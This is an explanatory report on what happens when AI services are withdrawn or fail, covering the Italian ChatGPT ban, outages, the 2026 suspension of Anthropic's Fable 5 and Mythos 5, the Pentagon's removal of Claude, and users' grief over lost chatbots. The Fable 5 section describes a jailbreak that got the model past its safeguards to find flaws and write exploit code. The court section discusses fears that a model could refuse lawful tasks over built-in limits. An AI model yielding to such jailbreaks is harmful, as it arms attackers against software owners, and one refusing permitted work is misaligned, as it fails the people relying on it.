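Investors seem to have marked down Italian companies that stood to gain from ChatGPT. Bertomeu and colleagues classed a company as highly exposed if it was in an industry, such as information or professional services, where ChatGPT could do or speed up many of the tasks. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the exposed Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse than their counterparts' shares, after adjusting for how less exposed companies did in each place.

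Slightly more than half of that gap arose because exposed companies elsewhere in Europe beat less exposed ones by 4.7%. The Italian stock market did not move significantly. To check whether exposed companies simply react more to bad news about Italy, Bertomeu and colleagues also looked at a warning about the country's credit rating in August 2022. Exposed companies did no worse than others then.

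Even if the ban caused the whole 9%, these companies did not necessarily produce 9% less, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, four weeks' profit, the length of the ban, is only about 0.4% of its value, while 9% is nearly two years' profit. Investors were probably worried about future restrictions on AI in Italy, which would also explain why the exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

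The same researchers found more direct evidence in the work of financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. They compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, so a change in a company's fortunes should have affected both groups. In the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban and that accuracy fell. Software for detecting AI-written text also suggested that they were using AI less. The loss was greatest among analysts whose earlier reports had looked most like AI writing, which makes the ban a more likely cause.

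### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Accidental outages give researchers many short cut-offs to study instead of one long one. Stock markets are a good place to study their effects because exchanges record the time of every trade to a fraction of a second.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, examined ChatGPT outages that occurred while American stock markets were open. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, eight major ones occurred between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to research trades rather than to place them. It was larger for companies that had just released news, which gave investors more to read.

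*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied private investors during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same interval on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The data do not show which investors used ChatGPT. Some may have switched to another chatbot, in which case the figures understate how much investors relied on AI.

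A fall in trading may not be harmful. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI helps share prices reflect companies' prospects more accurately in the long run, but a study by He found that prices were about 9% less volatile and trading was slightly cheaper during outages. In He's view, ChatGPT gives many private investors similar answers, so they make similar trades and overreact together. If so, markets may work better for a few hours without it. The fall in trading shows that investors depended on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how much harm the outages did.

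Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic extended this research to Claude and Gemini in a March 2026 paper. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they use data from March 2023 to November 2025 to examine how share prices respond to company news when AI services are down. They also separate severe failures at one provider from failures at several. That distinction matters for an AI shutdown because investors can switch to another chatbot only if it is still working.

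The Italian ban and the first two trading studies involved much weaker models than those of 2026, and much lighter use. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 700 million by mid-2025. In early 2023, a programmer typically asked a chatbot a question and copied the answer. Tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can now write, run and correct a program themselves, so losing them can stop work that nobody was doing by hand. But users now also have more good alternatives when a single service fails. The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models could be a more recent test, but other models stayed available, so it would mainly show how losing a preferred model affects users.

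### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time during part of one morning in the United States, so users could not count on switching to another service. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called the overlap unusual. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), converted to UTC.

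| Service | Trouble began | Recovery | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok | About 13:45 | Up to three and a half hours for some services | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, full recovery at 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45, according to users | About 15:15, according to users | None, as Google reported no outage |

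It is unclear whether Gemini failed. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, noted a spike in complaints about it but no official incident. Some people may have blamed Gemini for a fault elsewhere, or it may have had brief problems as users arrived from the other chatbots.

The three confirmed outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that use its computers. That led people to wonder whether the other services had a hidden dependency on its computers in Memphis. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also reported that the companies had not identified one.

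The companies' reliability figures make it unlikely, but not impossible, that the outages overlapped by coincidence. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for the Claude website. If the two failed independently, both would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days on average. A 34-minute overlap would then happen about once every three years, and less often with Grok failing too. Outages may also cluster at busy times of day, which would make a chance overlap more likely.

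The effects are harder to judge. Notebookcheck reports that complaints on Downdetector, where users report faults, peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT in the United States, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. Gemini had around 500. These numbers depend heavily on how many people use each service, and they don't measure how much work people lost. Monitor observed that the world carried on, although people who relied on Claude had to write their own code again.

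### What one day without an AI service might cost

Researchers have not measured what a whole day without a leading AI service would cost today, but a simple formula can give a rough range:

loss = users × hours affected × value per hour × share of work neither substituted nor caught up later

The hours affected are the extra time people would need to do the same things without AI. The table applies the formula to ChatGPT.

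| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700 million | 700 million | Weekly users in mid-2025, from He |
| Hours affected per user | 0.06 (about 4 minutes) | 0.31 (about 18 minutes) | 18 billion messages a week, also from He, with 1 or 5 minutes saved per message |
| Value per hour | $16.50 | $16.50 | GDP per person in Deloitte's middle group of countries |
| Share lost for good | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
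| **Loss in one day** | **$71 million** | **$1.8 billion** | |

Eighteen billion messages a week is about 3.7 per user per day. The time each message saves has to be assumed, and it would vary greatly between a joke and a legal contract. Deloitte's figure for GDP per person, mentioned earlier in connection with Iran, was $16,500 a year. If half the population works 2,000 hours a year, each hour of work produces $16.50. Valuing the time saved by every message at that rate probably overstates the financial loss, because people also use ChatGPT for personal matters.

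The last input affects the estimate as much as the time saved does, but there is less evidence for it. In the low case, most people switch to another chatbot or do the work the next day. The high case is closer to a halt of every hosted model, which would make switching much harder, although the formula still counts only ChatGPT's users.

Programmers may lose more than the average user. Bonabi and colleagues' 6.4% fall equals about 31 minutes of an eight-hour day, even though some of the programmers had other tools or a VPN, compared with only nine minutes per user in the high case after allowing for substitution. At $16.50 an hour, 31 minutes is worth about $8 million a day for every million programmers, and more in countries where programmers are well paid. But the 6.4% is an average over four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear overall fall in the first four working days, so the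 cost of a single day could be close to zero if people can postpone their work.

AI agents could raise the estimate. If one message in 20 set off a task that saved an hour, the average time saved per message would rise by three minutes, and the loss in the low case would rise from $71 million to about $280 million. But an agent can also work through the night after the service returns, so users might catch up on more of the delayed work.

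The count of 700 million users also excludes people who depend on ChatGPT's models only through other companies' software. To include them, an analyst would need records of how much work each program does, whether it can switch to another model, and what happens to the people waiting for an answer.

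## AI models withdrawn on government orders

In 2026 the US government twice ordered people to stop using AI models made by the American company Anthropic. In February it told federal agencies to stop using all of Anthropic's models, known as Claude, and the Pentagon took about seven months to finish. In June it barred foreigners from using two new models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. Most of the evidence comes from company statements, court documents and interviews, and it is much better on how the withdrawals happened than on the losses they caused.

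### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

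At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

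*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a serious jailbreak could have given the public abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release. Anonymous sources also said that officials worried about a group linked to China, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* treats that motive as unconfirmed.

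Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic also argued that no company can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the law sets out a clear and fair process.

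Both sides could have been acting reasonably. Officials who learn of a flaw in a model's safeguards can't know right away how much else it exposes, and they can reverse a suspension if they were wrong. But if weaker models could do the same things, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker. Anthropic's tests support its position, though it had a strong commercial interest in the result. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so the government may have asked before it ordered the suspension.

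### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI could comply by blocking Italian internet addresses. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but the June directive depended on the user's nationality. It applied to a French engineer working in Chicago but not to an American working in Paris, so blocking by country would have stopped the wrong people. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, which left no time to build one.

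Checking account holders' passports would not have identified every foreign user either, because many people use a model through their employer's software, which sends all requests from a single company account. Greenberg Traurig warned that the directive could cover foreign employees who used the models indirectly, even inside the United States. Anthropic might see only an American firm's account and not know who had typed the question.

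A government that wants to stop only some users of a hosted model therefore has to define them in a way the provider can check, or give the provider time to find out who they are. Approving named organisations is much easier, and that is how the government first let Mythos 5 return. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals. If enough companies do this, a future order might not have to stop everyone.

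### What customers did

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did its rivals' models. Even so, developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people can have depended on it heavily, but some had already found important uses for it. In early testing that Anthropic publicised, the payments company Stripe used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers over two months by hand. A company that had planned a similar project would have had to postpone it or try a weaker model, but its staff would still have known how to work without Fable 5, as they had the week before.

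Some software automatically adopts a supplier's newest model, so companies could also have started using Fable 5 without deciding to. Greenberg Traurig told clients to check even their software's rules for when a model fails, in case those still pointed to a suspended one. It also warned that switching to another model might need its own review, for example because a company may have promised customers to handle their data in a certain way or may have to test a new model before using it in a regulated business.

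Anthropic had promised some paying subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, but they got only the first three days. When the model came back, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to pay extra.

### How the models came back

Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department for two weeks. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Axios credits Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, with calming the dispute. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency also had to approve Fable 5's return.

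At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved, but it said publicly that this should not become normal practice. Holding back a new model is less disruptive than withdrawing an existing one, because nobody relies on the new model yet.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos models earlier in the month. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

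The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost 19 days offline. Tech Jacks Solutions mistakenly dated the return to 18 June, but Axios found the model still offline more than a week after that date.

Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic had to look for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and help to write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most advanced models before release and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It was already doing some of this work, so the suspension may have changed less than it seems.

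Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when customers got it back.

To make future decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. Its draft asks four things:

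- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker would need to use it
- how easily someone could find out about it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if, as Anthropic says, other models could do the same things. An agreed scale might help a government decide whether a jailbreak justifies stopping a model. But a company that scores jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to score them low, so officials would need a way to check the scores.

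### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US military had relied on Claude for much longer. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and it was the first advanced AI model on the military's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Military staff used Claude largely to sort and summarise intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting on its own, and that it could not launch a weapon. But it was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps commanders find targets and decide which matter most.

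In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

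The Pentagon argued that once the military has bought a tool, the law and the military should decide how to use it. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes its argument that a supplier could not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. This concern has some merit even if Anthropic is right about surveillance, because commanders need to know in advance whether their equipment will work. Amodei replied that the two limits concerned broad kinds of use and would not interfere with decisions during operations.

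On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. According to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

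Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work to another provider. The Pentagon already knew this would be difficult. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that other companies' models "are just behind" for specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). When the order came, xAI had recently agreed to supply its model, Grok, for classified systems, but sources doubted that it could fully replace Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems, though OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems within hours of the order.

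### Replacing an embedded tool

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and the military kept using Claude during the war. Amodei said it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat.

What people had built around Claude was harder to replace than the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Maven contained many instructions and automated sequences of tasks that people had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software after replacing the model. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data.

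New systems also need security approval before the military can use them. One contractor told Reuters that approval could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

Staff had to learn the new models' weaknesses too. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check, but another model makes different mistakes. Kahn worried that staff would at first keep looking for Claude's usual errors and trust the new model where they shouldn't. The switch would most affect those who had used Claude most and built the most around it.

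One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's work by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, including searches of large datasets. The official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but thought the change was wasteful. Another senior official agreed that programmers were frustrated about losing Claude Code, but said they should not depend on one tool.

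Others deliberately delayed. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were going slowly because they were still using Claude to set up automated work. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and keeping a quick way back. People who think an order may not last have reason to avoid expensive changes, even if they don't want to defy it.

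In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that he expected the rest to follow that month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic.

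The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that this came more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and that nobody has explained the delay. Part of the reason was probably that Claude was difficult to separate from other systems. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese article based mainly on BBC reporting, gives this explanation. Still, the Pentagon finished in far less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had expected for certification alone. It may have helped that xAI and OpenAI had agreements for classified systems from the beginning.

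It is hard to tell how well the replacements work. Michael said troops liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. A contractor had earlier told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Either account may be biased, since Michael was defending the policy and the contractor's colleagues had only just persuaded people in the military to use AI. Both could also be right, because the models had improved between the two statements.

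Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox, so the comparison does not measure what the military lost with Claude's withdrawal.

### When Claude left Maven

Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Early in the war with Iran, Capital Brief reported, citing sources in The Washington Post, that Claude was embedded in Maven and remained a key part of the campaign. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, but this covers only one branch of the military.

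Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But 吳 reports that several sources told the BBC the military had used Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran.

These accounts may not contradict each other. The BBC's sources could have meant other intelligence systems among the 10% that had not yet moved. Maven also has many users, and some may have stopped using Claude long before others. Or new work may have gone to other models while some older automated tasks still used Claude, in which case the official in charge and the system's users meant different things by "moved". Michael's statement is on the record but gives no date, and the BBC's sources are anonymous, so the safest conclusion is that most of Maven stopped using Claude between the spring and early September.

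### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it went to both because Hegseth had labelled it a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the designations in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, six months after Trump's order. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not let the company respond first. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models through hidden access to military systems, but by the time of the ruling it no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked such access. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a danger.

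The federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the designation under the other law, refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. MeriTalk quotes the judges' reasoning that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would involve the courts in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

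The judges focused on different risks. Lin mainly considered whether Anthropic might sabotage its own product, and found no good evidence that it would. The appeals court worried that a model might refuse a task because of its built-in limits, which could happen without sabotage. According to Lin's ruling, the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A sudden shutdown over those terms is therefore less likely, though a model's training can also lead it to refuse a task.

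Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and the final order let it continue moving from Claude to another one, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Lin struck down the wider punishment, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have kept Claude in the Pentagon, because neither court was deciding whether the Pentagon could stop using it.

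The dispute continued after Claude was withdrawn. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that no other court can review designations under that law, so the decision would let future governments punish any contractor they dislike (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

### Why one took hours and the other seven months

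One company controlled access to Fable 5 and decided to cut it off. Customers had no copy to keep running, so they had nothing to gain by delaying. The Pentagon's Claude ran inside classified systems that Anthropic could not see into, and Anthropic probably could not have switched it off there on its own. Many offices and contractors had to stop using Claude, and each could take its time while the model still worked.

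The two models had also been in use for very different lengths of time. One had been available for three days, which is too short for most organisations to rewrite their software or retrain their staff. Parts of the military, by February 2026, had been building on Claude for more than a year. As in the planned retirements that auditors have examined, much of the time spent withdrawing it went on dealing with what people had added to the system since its introduction.

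But the Pentagon could have blocked Claude on the first day, just before a war, and left its staff to manage without it. The government instead chose to keep Claude running until replacements were ready, so the seven months mostly reflect how long it took to replace. Fable 5's customers had to find replacements after it was already gone. In an emergency, a government could stop an embedded model much faster than the Pentagon did, but with more disruption for the people who depended on it.

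Anthropic's cooperation also made both withdrawals easier. In February it offered to help the Pentagon stop using its models, and in June it obeyed an order it disagreed with. It had commercial reasons to avoid a longer fight in June, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would not welcome the risk of the government turning off its products again. A company with less to lose, or one outside American control, might not have acted so quickly.

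In both cases, people could move to another advanced model. Fable 5's users had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the Pentagon had several companies competing to replace Anthropic. The overlapping chatbot outages of September 2026 came closer to a halt of all AI but lasted only part of a day. If the February order had covered every AI model, the Pentagon would have had nowhere to move 90% of its classified AI work, and far more of its staff would have ended up using Excel.

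## What users report when an AI service is taken away

Some Pentagon staff were slow to give up Claude because it made their work easier. Many people who lost an AI system they used for companionship describe the loss as a bereavement. Diaries, interviews and online posts can help explain why people put off a task or mourn a chatbot, but they come from people who chose to share their experiences.

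### Four working days without a chatbot

Researchers asked heavy users in South Korea to give up large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for four working days in a row (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*). They recruited 11 people online and excluded one who did not follow the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

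Participants relied on willpower, but could install a browser extension that blocked chatbots if they found it too hard. Whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, they recorded what they had wanted to ask, how stressed they felt and how they would manage instead. They had to write at least five entries a day. They wrote 200 in total, exactly the minimum required, so the count is a poor measure of how often they missed the chatbots. Each participant also gave an interview of about an hour afterwards.

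Participants now found searching the web tiring. They were used to asking for what they wanted in ordinary language, and choosing keywords and combining the results felt like too much work. Tasks also took longer than they expected, and the English teacher became nervous about how long it took to find materials.

Participants often did less. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and others left tasks until the study was over. Some asked other people for help, which they had avoided for fear of being a nuisance, and two found this more useful than asking a chatbot.

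Participants also benefited. They understood their work better when they had to do the reasoning themselves, and felt the results were more their own. Having less time made them decide which tasks mattered. One graduate student concluded that she was a researcher, not a developer, and did not need to learn to code without AI. All ten said using language models had held back their skills, and the software developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

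A real halt could be harder on people than this study was, because the participants knew when it would end. One said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. But some of their discomfort came from competing with people who still had chatbots, which would not happen in a halt for everyone. The study did not measure output, so the research on Italy's ChatGPT ban is a better guide to how much output people lose.

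### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut expected that emotional attachment would make AI systems harder to stop. OpenAI has tested this twice with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

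OpenAI then gave its newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure applied to all of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in mid-2025, 700,000 people would still have been choosing GPT-4o each day. The share was probably higher among paying subscribers, since most other users could not choose the model.

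The second protest was larger. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, but this time OpenAI went ahead with it. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed from that interface the version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT.

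About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping the model. Wu used another OpenAI model to sort them, and a post could count under two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
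| No equivalent substitute | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a history of working together | 11% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but far from the only one. A user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) thought that a companion called Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Another said that using the new model was "like meeting a new person". But the comments from Japanese and English speakers in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also include complaints that GPT-5 reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

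*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were colder and, as its title suggests, did not attribute the difference to empathy. It treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement of the new models' abilities. If that is right, a better-performing replacement might not satisfy these users. OpenAI had also described reducing unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements, so some users may have wanted back what the company was trying to remove.

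### Losing an AI companion

The AI companion app Character.AI had 28 million active users and its rival Replika had 2.5 million, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The 101 Replika users who answered the paper's survey on Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. The paper also reports that typical Replika users have few friends offline, so some of the people who would miss a companion most may have few others to turn to.

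Replika provides some of the earliest evidence of what happens when a company changes an AI companion without warning. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

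De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software classed about 23 posts a day as negative before the removal and 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose only from 24 to 60. The mood did not worsen in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal is a likely cause.

After the change, posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The rise is worrying, but such posts were still rare, and keyword searches can mislead. When the researchers read 100 posts related to subjects such as depression, they judged that 34 explicitly described mental health struggles and 24 linked them to losing the companion.

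Soulmate, another companion app, closed completely at the end of September 2023. Users had about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about a day. In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Banks analysed answers that 58 users wrote in the days before and after the closure. Most described it as a death, literally or metaphorically. Most also saved their companion's personality to recreate it on another service.

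A larger withdrawal came in July 2026, when new Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect and several companies removed companions that users had built. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 89 discussions of the withdrawal on the social network RedNote. Users argued over whether to blame the government or the companies, because the rules did not prescribe one way of withdrawing companions and some companion apps kept running with new restrictions. Some users of Doubao, ByteDance's general AI service, called for bad reviews of another ByteDance app, Maoxiang, to pressure the company. Maoxiang's users objected that this could harm their own companions.

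### How typical and how lasting the distress is

All of these studies rely on people who volunteered or posted. Banks recruited through a forum where people were already discussing the closure, and someone who had deleted Soulmate and forgotten about it had little reason to reply. The #keep4o posts came from people who wanted GPT-4o back, and each account wrote about ten posts on average. The posts can show why those people objected, but not what share of ChatGPT's users agreed.

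The users who post most about a shutdown are not necessarily the most attached. In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) followed 114 accounts that posted on the social network Weibo both before and after Doubao's withdrawal about the withdrawal itself. These accounts averaged 15 posts between the announcement and the shutdown, while accounts that posted only in that period averaged fewer than two. The more active accounts wrote about companionship, farewells or shared memories in 26% of their posts, compared with 35% for the other group.

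It is also unclear how long the distress lasts. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* says the rise in negative Replika posts persisted for close to a month. But the data stopped at the end of February, less than four weeks after the change, so the rise could have lasted much longer or faded in March. Ling and Zou stopped collecting posts 11 days after Doubao's shutdown.

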